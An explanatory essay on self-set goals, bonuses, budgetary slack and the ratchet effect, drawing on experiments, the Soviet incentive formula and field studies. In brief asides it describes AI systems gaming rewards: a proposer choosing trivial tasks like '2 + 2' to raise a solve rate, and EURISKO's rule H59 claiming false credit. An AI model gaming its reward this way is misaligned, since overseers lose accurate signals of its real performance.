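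A later paper, *Motivated to disengage*, argues that the rewards for reaching a goal do not fully explain such cheating, and examines people's commitment to the goal. In the 2004 experiment, students who overstated their results had reported about the same commitment as those who didn't.

### The dispute over side effects

*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) accepts that hundreds of studies have found that specific, challenging goals improve performance, but argues that managers prescribe goals too freely. It lists the side effects as neglect of work outside the goal, distorted attitudes to risk, unethical behaviour, less learning, damage to an organisation's culture and weaker interest in the work itself.

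In the early 1990s, the American retailer Sears set difficult goals for the service advisers in its car-repair departments. Schweitzer and colleagues recount that California regulators then found unnecessary repairs in 90% of the cases they investigated, and that the company's chairman admitted the goals had contributed to the problem.

Locke and Latham replied that the critics relied on anecdotes and fell short of good scholarship. The critics responded in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009). The two sides were partly arguing about different outcomes. A study that counts only units of output cannot detect neglected work or unnecessary repairs, so hundreds of such studies do little to rule out these side effects. But a case like Sears doesn't show how common they are.

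### What a bonus does to the choice of goal

An employee who can choose the goal may choose a low one, and how much this pays depends on the bonus. Suppose that a worker solves puzzles and has an even chance of finishing at least 44 in a session. The invented figures below compare a fixed bonus of $8 for reaching any goal with a bonus of $0.20 for each puzzle in the goal:

| Goal | Chance of reaching it | Expected fixed bonus | Expected rising bonus |
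|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $8.00 | $0.00 |
| 20 | 100% | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| 35 | 90% | $7.20 | $6.30 |
| 44 | 50% | $4.00 | $4.40 |
| 55 | 10% | $0.80 | $1.10 |

With the fixed bonus, the worker should choose a goal she is certain to reach, and a goal of zero is as good as a goal of 20. A proposer rewarded for the solver's success rate has the same incentive, and it learns to ask for 2 + 2. The rising bonus makes trivial goals worthless, but the best goal in the table under this bonus is still 35, well below what she will probably achieve.

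Gonzalez-Jimenez, Dalton and Noussair (2019), in *The Dark Side of Monetary Bonuses*, analyse the rising bonus with a model in which goals run from 0 to 1 and the chance of reaching a goal *g* is 1 − *g*. If the bonus is *b* times the goal,

expected bonus = *bg*(1 − *g*).

This is highest when *g* is 0.5. It is the same curve as *s*(1 − *s*), which some AI systems use to favour tasks of intermediate difficulty.

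### Counting zeros

Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues then tested the rising bonus on students at the University of Arizona. The students counted the zeros in tables of 100 zeros and ones, for six rounds of five minutes, and a computer checked their answers. Two groups chose a goal before each round:

| Contract | Average total goal | Average tables solved |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 per table | – | 42.2 |
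| $0.50 per table | – | 42.1 |
| $0.20 per table and an unpaid goal | 48.8 | 47.6 |
| $0.20 per table and a bonus of $0.20 × the goal, if reached | 37.5 | 42.9 |

The bonus lowered the goals students set. Part of the gap in the averages comes from extreme goals: one student with unpaid goals aimed for 180 tables in total, though nobody in the experiment solved more than 86. But the median goal was also lower with the bonus, at 38 tables compared with 45 without it, and a statistical test that used only the ranking of the goals confirmed the difference.

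The evidence that the bonus lowered output is weaker. Students with unpaid goals solved 11% more tables than those with paid goals, but chance alone would produce a gap that large in the predicted direction about 7% of the time. The paper also reports a regression that understates the uncertainty, which makes the result look much firmer. The regression assumes that the variance of the students' totals equals their mean, but the variance was about five times as large.

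Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the low goals students set when a bonus depended on meeting them to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A student who misses her goal loses a bonus she had hoped for, and she can reduce that risk by aiming lower. The researchers measured loss aversion separately, using choices between gambles, and found that the bonus lowered goals more among loss-averse students. However, the worker in the invented example aims low without any loss aversion, because a goal of 35 pays best.

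Dalton, Gonzalez Jimenez and Noussair (2016), in *Self-Chosen Goals*, found that people who are paid for reaching goals they set themselves systematically exceed those goals. Compared with ordinary pay per unit, paying for self-chosen goals raised men's output but not women's. Women set lower goals than men and exceeded them by more. A goal that workers easily exceed is a poor forecast of what they can do, and some organisations have tried contracts that reward workers for setting honest targets.

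### Finding books in a library

Goerg and Kube (2013), in *Goals (th)at Work?*, tested similar contracts in a real job. They hired people for half a day to find books in a German research library that was reorganising its shelves. Each worker searched alone for three hours and scanned every book, so nobody could overstate the total. All received €22 plus a payment that depended on their contract:

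| Who set the goal | Extra payment | Average books found |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0.10 per book | 102 |
| Worker | €0.10 per book, whether or not the worker reached the goal | 117 |
| Worker | €0.10 × the goal, if reached | 116 |
| Employer, at 100 | €10, if reached | 112 |
| Employer, at 50 | €5, if reached | 92 |

Under the third contract, a worker who found 110 books earned €8 if their goal was 80, €11 if it was 110 and no extra payment if it was 120. The average goal was about 100, so workers again tended to aim below what they could do. According to Medical Xpress (2012), workers who lost nothing by missing their goal overestimated how many books they would find.

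Unlike in Arizona, output was almost the same whether or not money was attached to the goal, possibly because the bonus in the library replaced the piece rate, whereas in Arizona it was added to one. Goals that were too low for a worker did less harm than might be expected. With a goal of 50, the average worker found 42 more books than the contract paid for. But able workers seem to have held back when the employer set the goal at 100, whereas those who could choose set themselves higher goals and worked more.

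Cettolin, Cole and Dalton (2024), in *Improving Workers' Performance in Small Firms*, studied goals that carried no financial reward in small cassava-processing firms in Ghana. They trained workers to track their daily output and randomly assigned some of them to set daily production goals as well. Setting goals raised output by 16% and productivity by 8%. But at least one laboratory experiment found that a personal goal with no money attached made no difference to performance.

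### Why anyone would choose a hard goal

If a goal carries no bonus, a person loses no money by aiming high, but gains none either. The usual explanation for why such a goal motivates again involves loss aversion. As IZA World of Labor's *Goal setting and worker motivation* explains, output below the goal feels like a loss, and people will work harder to avoid it. Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues write the satisfaction from an output *y* and a goal *g* as

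μ(*y* − *g*) if the person reaches the goal

−μλ(*g* − *y*) if the person falls short.

Here μ is how much the person cares about the goal and λ is how much more a loss matters than a gain. For the median student in their experiment, λ was about 2.1. Solving one more table therefore brings about twice as much satisfaction below the goal as above it.

The model explains why a hard goal makes people work, but not why they would set one. For any given output, both lines of the formula give more satisfaction when the goal is lower, so a person who cared only about feeling successful would set a goal of zero. The model avoids this conclusion because its term for falling short becomes a benefit when expected output exceeds the goal, which is hard to interpret. The students may simply have written down what they hoped to do.

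Self-control is a more convincing reason to set a demanding goal. Someone who wants to work tomorrow but expects to feel lazy can set a demanding goal today so that slacking will feel like failure. *Does Goal Revision Undermine Self-Regulation Through Goals?* reports an experiment that fits this idea, in which people who set a goal some days before an online task chose higher goals than people who set one just before starting. But people can easily and quietly lower a private goal when the work begins, and the early goals led to more work only when people explicitly revised them and then received a reminder of the revised goal.

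### Choosing a penalty

A contract can make a self-chosen goal harder to abandon. In a year-long experiment that Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan published in 2015, workers at an Indian data-entry firm could choose a production target. Those who reached it earned the normal rate, and those who fell short earned less.

Suppose workers earn $1 per 100 entries if they meet their target and $0.50 per 100 if they miss it. A worker who makes 4,000 entries earns $40 with a target of zero or 4,000, but only $20 with a target of 5,000. A higher target never increases pay for the same work, so someone with perfect self-control who cared only about money would choose a target of zero.

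Even so, workers chose a target above zero about a third of the time, and having this option raised output by roughly 2%. This is good evidence that some people want protection against their own future laziness, because they accepted a financial risk to get it. Workers chose the trivial target of zero the other two thirds of the time. Goerg and Kube point out that their library contract gives every worker a reason to set a meaningful goal, since a goal of zero earns no bonus.

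### Goals for grades and goals for tasks

Students who set themselves a target grade only partly control whether they reach it. *Performance Incentives in Education* (Campos-Mercade, Thiemann and Wengström, 2025) reports an experiment with 425 economics students at Lund University in Sweden. The researchers offered some students 2,000 kronor (about $220) for a grade of C or better, and others 4,000 kronor for an A. They offered a third group the reward for whichever of these two goals each student had said they preferred, and offered a control group nothing.

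When asked beforehand, 86% of the students preferred the C goal. Students who were more willing to take risks, or who had earned an A in the previous course, were more likely to prefer the A goal. On average, students estimated a 45% chance of earning an A with the A goal and an 80% chance of earning at least a C with the C goal. By these estimates, the A goal had a slightly higher expected payout, about 1,800 kronor compared with 1,600.

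The estimates were far too optimistic. Only 5% of the students who took the exam got an A, and 44% got at least a C. At those rates, the A goal had an expected payout of 200 kronor and the C goal 880, so the lower goal was a sensible choice for most students and not a way of avoiding effort.

The payments backfired, as students with a paid goal scored 0.20 standard deviations lower overall than the control group. The drop was 0.30 for students assigned an A goal, 0.17 for those assigned a C goal, and 0.17 for those who chose their goal. Only the overall drop and the drop for the assigned A goal were statistically significant at the 5% level. The C-goal and choice groups were bound to have similar results because most students in the choice group also had the C goal.

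Students who received a goal they had not preferred did 0.36 standard deviations worse than the control group, compared with 0.15 for those who received their preferred goal. These estimates are too uncertain to establish that choice reduced the harm. The cause of the harm is also unclear, since students with paid goals did not report studying less and did no worse on their homework. Campos-Mercade and colleagues suggest that some students aimed too high and became discouraged during the exam when they realized they would not get the grade.

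Clark and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of goals that students set for themselves without payment. Some students chose a grade or score to aim for in a course. Others chose how many online practice exams to complete, which they could control more directly than their grade. Setting a practice exam goal led students to complete more practice exams and improved their course results, while setting a grade goal had no clear effect.

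The task goal resembles a subgoal chosen by an AI system, because it is useful only if the practice helps with the course. The practice did help, and the researchers knew this because the course had its own exam. Counting completed practice exams would not have shown it, since a student could have rushed through them to reach the goal.

### What moves a goal up or down

The best-supported finding is that people who were offered a bonus for reaching their own goal set lower goals than people with no money at stake, and usually lower than they could manage. Paying larger bonuses for higher goals reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. However, most direct comparisons used short, simple tasks. People who set goals repeatedly might learn to exploit the bonus scheme or to judge their abilities better.

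It is less certain why people choose demanding goals. The Indian experiment supports self-control as one motive, because workers earned less when they missed the goals they had set. An ambitious goal with no money at stake is weaker evidence of motivation, since the person may just have overestimated what they would achieve.

The largest gap in this research is cheating on goals people choose themselves. A scanner counted the library books, a computer marked the tables of zeros and teachers graded the exams, so people in those experiments could lower their goals but had little chance to lie about reaching them. The students who made words could lie about their results but could not lower the goal. An experiment that allowed both could measure how often people choose an easy goal rather than lie about reaching a harder one.

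## Organisations that pay people for targets they set themselves

In many firms, employees who earn a bonus for meeting a target also help set it. A sales manager proposes a target for next year, her superior questions it, and they agree on a number. She usually knows her market better than he does, so he cannot easily tell a cautious forecast from a deliberately low one.

If a manager expects to sell 100 units and sets her target at 80, she will probably collect the bonus even in a poor year. Accountants call the 20-unit difference budgetary slack. In experiments on self-chosen goals, people with a bonus at stake also set low goals.

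Firms set new targets every year, and if next year's target depends on this year's result, managers have a second incentive, which is to hold back. A manager who could sell 100 units may stop at 80, because selling 100 would make the next bonus harder to earn. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after a wheel that turns only one way. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) calls the use of current results to set future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning".

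### Budgets as negotiations

Jensen (2003) argues in *Paying People to Lie* that companies destroy value by tying managers' pay to their budgets. He describes one company's annual budget round. Division heads looked for forecasts that they would very probably achieve but that were not low enough to infuriate the chief executive. The forecasts never added up to the profit top executives wanted, so the two sides spent July dividing up the gap, and the better negotiators took on less of it. Over five years, the company hit only its net income target. Revenues and expenses were at least 10% off, and managers often cut research and investment to reach the profit figure that determined their bonuses.

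A low forecast can do more harm than an undeserved bonus, because other people rely on the forecast. At a large drinks company, a regional head of sales predicted far less demand than he expected, so that he could easily exceed the figure. The production staff believed him, and the region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season.

Demanding higher targets does not necessarily help. In another of Jensen's cases, a new chief executive insisted on ambitious goals but kept a bonus that depended on meeting the budget. Managers spent much of the year lobbying for smaller targets. When they saw they would miss their targets anyway, they gave up on that year and waited for lower ones the next year.

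Managers can also manipulate the result. One group shipped unfinished machines from England to a Dutch warehouse and completed them there, at extra cost, to record the sales in time for their bonuses. Another shipped fruit baskets that weighed the same as the company's product and recorded them as sales. Those sales records were false, like the credit that EURISKO's rule H59 claimed.

Jensen chose his cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. He acknowledges that nobody has a good overall estimate of its cost. His best figure comes from Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded his and his colleagues' output. Roy estimated that output would rise by 33% to 150% if the workers stopped holding back. Jensen concludes that gains of 50% to 100% are possible wherever such schemes exist, but one shop is weak evidence for such a general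 claim.

Slack is hard to measure because only the manager knows what she expected. If she beats her target by 20%, the cause may be slack, luck or hard work. Researchers were also slow to look for it. Anderson, Dekker and Sedatole (2010), in *An empirical examination of goals and performance-to-goal*, point out that earlier field studies of bonus plans measured how the plans affected performance but not how they affected the goals, even though managers often helped to set those goals.

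### Paying for results and ignoring the target

Jensen proposes keeping budgets for planning but no longer basing pay on them. If a manager earns $1 per unit sold, with no threshold or cap, selling 100 units earns her $100 whether her target was 80 or 120, so she gains nothing by arguing for the lower target.

Jensen expects managers to give unbiased forecasts once they no longer earn more by lying. But a manager whose pay doesn't depend on her forecast also gains nothing from making it accurate, so she may not put much effort into it. Jensen also accepts, citing Schweitzer and colleagues, that a goal can encourage false claims even when no pay depends on it.

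The measure of results matters too. Jensen warns against ratios, because a manager can improve a ratio by dropping worthwhile work. Suppose capital costs 10% a year and a manager can make two investments:

| Investments made | Cost | Annual return | Return as a share of cost | Profit after the cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small one | $1,000 | $400 | 40% | $300 |
| Large one | $10,000 | $2,000 | 20% | $1,000 |
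| Both | $11,000 | $2,400 | 22% | $1,300 |

The company does best if a manager makes both investments, but a manager who earns a bonus for percentage return will make only the small one. A solve rate has the same weakness because it is also a ratio.

### A formula that rewards honest targets

Central planners in the Soviet Union needed targets because a factory that uses another factory's parts has to know in advance how many to expect. Too few parts can stop its production, and unexpected extra parts may be nearly worthless. The planners therefore needed honest forecasts from managers who had strong reasons to ask for a low quota.

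A Soviet reform that began in 1971 tried to obtain them with a new bonus formula, which Weitzman analysed in *The new Soviet incentive model* in 1976. It had three stages:

1. The planners gave an enterprise a tentative target and a tentative bonus for meeting it.
2. The enterprise chose its own target. Each unit above the tentative target added *b* to the planned bonus, and each unit below it subtracted *b*.
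3. After production, the enterprise gained a further *a* for each unit above its own target, or lost *c* for each unit short of it.

The coefficients must satisfy 0 < *a* < *b* < *c*. If the tentative bonus equals *b* times the tentative target, the formula simplifies to

bonus = *b* × target + *a* × (output − target) if the enterprise reaches its target

bonus = *b* × target − *c* × (target − output) if it falls short.

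Suppose that *a* is 1, *b* is 2 and *c* is 3, and that the manager knows the enterprise will produce 100 units:

| Target chosen | Bonus for the target | Adjustment after production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | +20 | 180 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 120 | 240 | −60 | 180 |

The manager earns the most by setting an honest target. If he sets it 20 units too low, he earns 1 instead of 2 on each of the last 20 units. If he sets it 20 units too high, he collects 2 for each of the 20 units he won't produce, but then loses 3 for each.

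In practice, he can't be sure of his output. Raising the target by one unit gains him *b* − *a* if he reaches the new figure and costs him *c* − *b* if he doesn't. The two balance when

probability of missing the target = (*b* − *a*) ÷ (*c* − *a*).

Here that is 1/2, so he should choose a target he is as likely to miss as to meet. If every output from 80 to 120 is equally likely, the best target is 100, which gives an average bonus of 190. A target of either 80 or 120 gives an average bonus of 180.

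The Soviet formula penalises a narrow miss less than the contract Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues tested, in which a student who missed her goal by one table lost the whole bonus for meeting it. A manager who narrowly misses loses little, so he has less reason to set his target well below what he expects to achieve.

Planners could also choose how cautious the targets would be. If *c* were 5 instead of 3, the enterprise would do best to set a target that it missed only a quarter of the time, which is 90 in the example. Weitzman recommended making *b* proportional to the value of a unit promised in advance, *a* to the value of an unexpected extra unit, and *c* to the cost of an unexpected shortage. For raw materials, *c* should be high, because a shortage spreads to every factory that uses them. The Soviet instructions required only that *a* be at least 30% below *b* and *c* at least 30% above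 it, and Weitzman saw no evidence that planners had seriously analysed the choice.

### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that managers want the highest average bonus. A manager who dislikes risk would choose a lower target. The calculation also assumes a single measure of success, with the inputs and the mix of products fixed. A manager who could switch to a product that was easier to make could set an honest target for the number of units and still defeat the purpose of the plan.

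The Soviet manager chose how many units to promise, but the planners decided what counted as a unit. An AI proposer usually writes its own questions, so it also chooses what the task is. Rewarding it for accurately forecasting the solve rate would not stop it from asking for 2 + 2, because it could forecast the solve rate for that question perfectly.

Weitzman first treats output as a matter of luck, then allows for effort. If making up a missing unit takes effort that the manager values at less than *c*, he will make the effort and avoid the penalty. The enterprise then always reaches its target, so the other factories can rely on the figure.

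The most important assumption here is that the manager thinks only about the present period. Weitzman made it to keep the mathematics manageable. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977), a comment on Weitzman's paper, began to analyse a second period in which the planners adjust the tentative target to past results.

### How the ratchet undoes the formula

Suppose that the planners set each year's tentative target equal to the previous year's output and always attach a bonus of 160 to it. The previous year's output was 80, *b* is still 2, and the manager always sets an accurate target. He can carry on producing 80 units or work harder and produce 100:

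| Year | Bonus if output stays at 80 | Bonus if output rises to 100 and stays there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 200 |
| 2 | 160 | 160 |
| 3 | 160 | 160 |

The harder work earns him 40 once, but he has to repeat the effort every year. Exceeding his own target is even worse, because each extra unit earns him 1 this year and costs him 2 next year.

With accurate targets, each year's bonus is 160 + 2 × (this year's output − last year's output). When the bonuses are added up over several years, the outputs in between cancel, so among the outputs only the first and last affect the total. Potential-based shaping relies on the same cancellation, but there the agent also receives its main reward. Here the bonus is the main reward, so the cancellation removes most of the reason to produce more in the years between.

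The manager still has an incentive to be honest about what he will produce this year, but the formula no longer gives him a good reason to produce as much as he can. Weitzman distinguishes the static problem, which biases enterprises' reports of what they can produce, from the dynamic problem, which biases how much they produce.

The Soviet reform tried to limit the dynamic problem by fixing the figures for five years at a time. Jensen similarly recommends that companies set the bonus line several years ahead and not move it in response to results. Weitzman thought the longer delay made the ratchet much weaker but did not remove it, since good performance could still lead to a harder plan later.

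A five-year promise also helps only if managers believe it. The Soviet instructions had vague provisions for reassigning targets in extraordinary situations, and Weitzman did not know how often planners used them. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole observe in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that planners typically revise such schemes after seeing a firm's results. Grigoriadis states in lecture slides that the Soviet scheme failed because planners responded to good results by raising targets. The theory predicts this failure, but the slides give no figures for it.

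### Sales forecasts at IBM in Brazil

In 1978, Jacob Gonik described a scheme with the same structure that he had introduced for IBM's salespeople in Brazil. According to Fangruo Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, each salesperson submitted a forecast for their territory, and their pay depended on both the forecast and their actual sales. The coefficients from the Soviet example show how such a pay table works (IBM's own figures were on a different scale):

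| Actual sales | Pay with a forecast of 50 | Pay with a forecast of 100 | Pay with a forecast of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 150 | 200 | 150 |
| 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |

Pay is highest in each row when the forecast is accurate. Within each column, pay rises with sales, so a salesperson who has already submitted a forecast still gains by selling more. Someone who forecast 50 but finds they can sell 100 is paid 150 if they sell 100 and only 100 if they stop at 50.

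Gonik reported that the scheme worked, which is encouraging, but he had designed it himself. A salesperson's forecast can also be accurate because they stopped selling when they reached it. A good test would compare both total sales and forecasting errors with those of similar salespeople on an ordinary quota.

Chen used a mathematical model to compare the scheme with an alternative. The model has one salesperson, and only they know whether the market is good or bad. A risk-averse salesperson may not forecast exactly what they expect to sell, but in the model their forecast is off by the same amount in both markets, so the firm can correct for the error when it plans production.

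The alternative is to let salespeople choose between two contracts, each with a salary and a commission. Suppose one pays 60 plus 0.5 per unit sold and the other pays 10 plus 1 per unit. A salesperson who expects to sell 80 units would earn 100 with the first and 90 with the second. One who expects to sell 130 would earn 125 with the first and 140 with the second. The firm can infer from their choice what kind of market they expect, without setting a target that they could miss.

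In Chen's numerical tests, the firm made more profit with the choice of contracts than with Gonik's scheme. Under Gonik's scheme, the salesperson puts in the same effort in both markets, because effort depends only on *b*. With two contracts, the firm can offer a high commission in the good market and a lower one in the bad market. The lower commission discourages effort when the market is bad, but it also gives the salesperson less reason to pretend that a good market is bad. The model covers a single period, so it leaves out the possibility that the firm uses this year's choice to set next year's terms.

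### What the ratchet cost a drinks company

*Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) is a study of the ratchet effect at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. About half of the salespeople's pay depended on their sales as a share of a monthly goal. They did not set these goals themselves, so the study covers the ratchet effect but not slack.

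Until August 2016, supervisors in the company's big-city beer and soft-drink units set the goals as they liked. Some raised a salesperson's goals sharply after a good month and others hardly did. The company then moved these units to a formula that it already used elsewhere:

goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales in the same month last year.

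The formula also ratchets. A salesperson who sells 100 extra cases in March will have goals that are 25 cases higher in April, 15 higher in May, 10 higher in June and 50 higher the following March, a total increase of 100 cases. Because the formula treats everyone alike, switching to it reduced ratcheting for people whose supervisors had done a lot of it and increased it for the others.

Bojilov and colleagues compared these groups before and after the change, and estimated that reducing a supervisor's ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average. Going from no ratcheting to some hurt sales twice as much as going from an average level to a high one. They estimated that ending ratcheting altogether would raise sales by 34% to 39%, but they treat this as an upper limit because no company can credibly promise never to look at past sales.

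The reorganisation also changed other things that could have affected sales. The researchers used survey data to control for these changes and examined salespeople whose units had used the formula throughout. Their comparison is much stronger evidence than Roy's records, though it still comes from one company.

An earlier experiment at CCU helps explain the result. In 2013, Brahm and Poblete raised the goals for one type of product and lowered them for another. Salespeople whose supervisors did not ratchet sold more of the product with the lower goal, where extra effort now paid better. Those whose supervisors ratcheted heavily sold less of that product and more of the other, which makes sense if they expected high sales to push the lower goal straight back up.

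After the reorganisation, daily sales also fell as people approached their monthly goals:

| Share of the monthly goal already reached | Daily sales compared with days below 80% |
|---|---|
| 80–90% | −8.3% |
| 90–100% | −11.8% |
| 100–110% | −18.1% |
| 110–120% | −23.4% |
| Over 120% | −27.0% |

This pattern is weaker evidence of a ratchet because the commission flattened out and then stopped rising at 125% of the goal, so salespeople had a reason to slow down even if next month's goal did not depend on this month's sales. However, a union document supports the ratchet explanation. It described the company's way of setting goals as a "brake on sales" and quoted a salesperson who chose to just meet the goals.

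### Teachers' objectives for their own pupils

Some US school districts, including Denver and Austin, have paid teachers for meeting student learning objectives. A teacher sets a target for what the pupils will learn, and the school approves it. The teacher, like the sales manager, knows more than the person who approves the target. Like a validity gate, approval can reject an absurdly low objective but not one that is only a little too easy. Teachers could therefore meet most of their objectives because they taught well or because the objectives were easy. To tell which, a district would need to compare the results with pupils' progress on a test that the teacher neither chose nor marked.

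Schools can also face a ratchet when somebody else sets the target. Bojilov and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Macartney of schools that earned a bonus if their pupils' scores rose enough from their previous level. A high score one year therefore made the next year's target harder. Pupils' performance fell under these schemes, which is consistent with teachers holding back. But the study's data were for whole schools, so they don't show what individual teachers did.

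### When targets rise without causing harm

A rising target does not always discourage people. If a manager's expected result goes from 100 to 120 and her target goes from 100 to 110, the new target is higher but easier to meet, so she keeps part of the benefit of doing well.

Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine annual surveys of senior managers from 2011 to 2019 and found that targets rose after a good year, but managers then rated them as less difficult. This was most noticeable where managers knew more than their superiors about future results and where long-term promises were more credible. The researchers conclude that these managers did not face a ratchet effect, and that earlier tests could detect one where none existed. Their measure relies on managers' own judgements of difficulty, but the findings show why rising targets alone do not prove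 that people are holding back.

Competition for workers also seems to matter. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), people held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and hardly at all when there was. Bojilov and colleagues point out that CCU faced little competition for its salespeople, which may be partly why they found such a large effect.

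Another way to weaken the ratchet is to base part of each target on other people's results. The business school IESE (2015) describes a five-year study of a company with hundreds of branches that found targets worked best when they took account of employees in similar roles. If a branch's target follows the average of ten branches, selling 100 extra units raises its own target by 10 instead of 100. The other nine targets rise as well, so the ten managers would gain by agreeing to hold back together. A laboratory experiment by Cardella and Depew, summarised by Bojilov and colleagues, suggests that this requires coordination. When the experimenters measured only a group's total output, people restricted it only if they could talk to one another.
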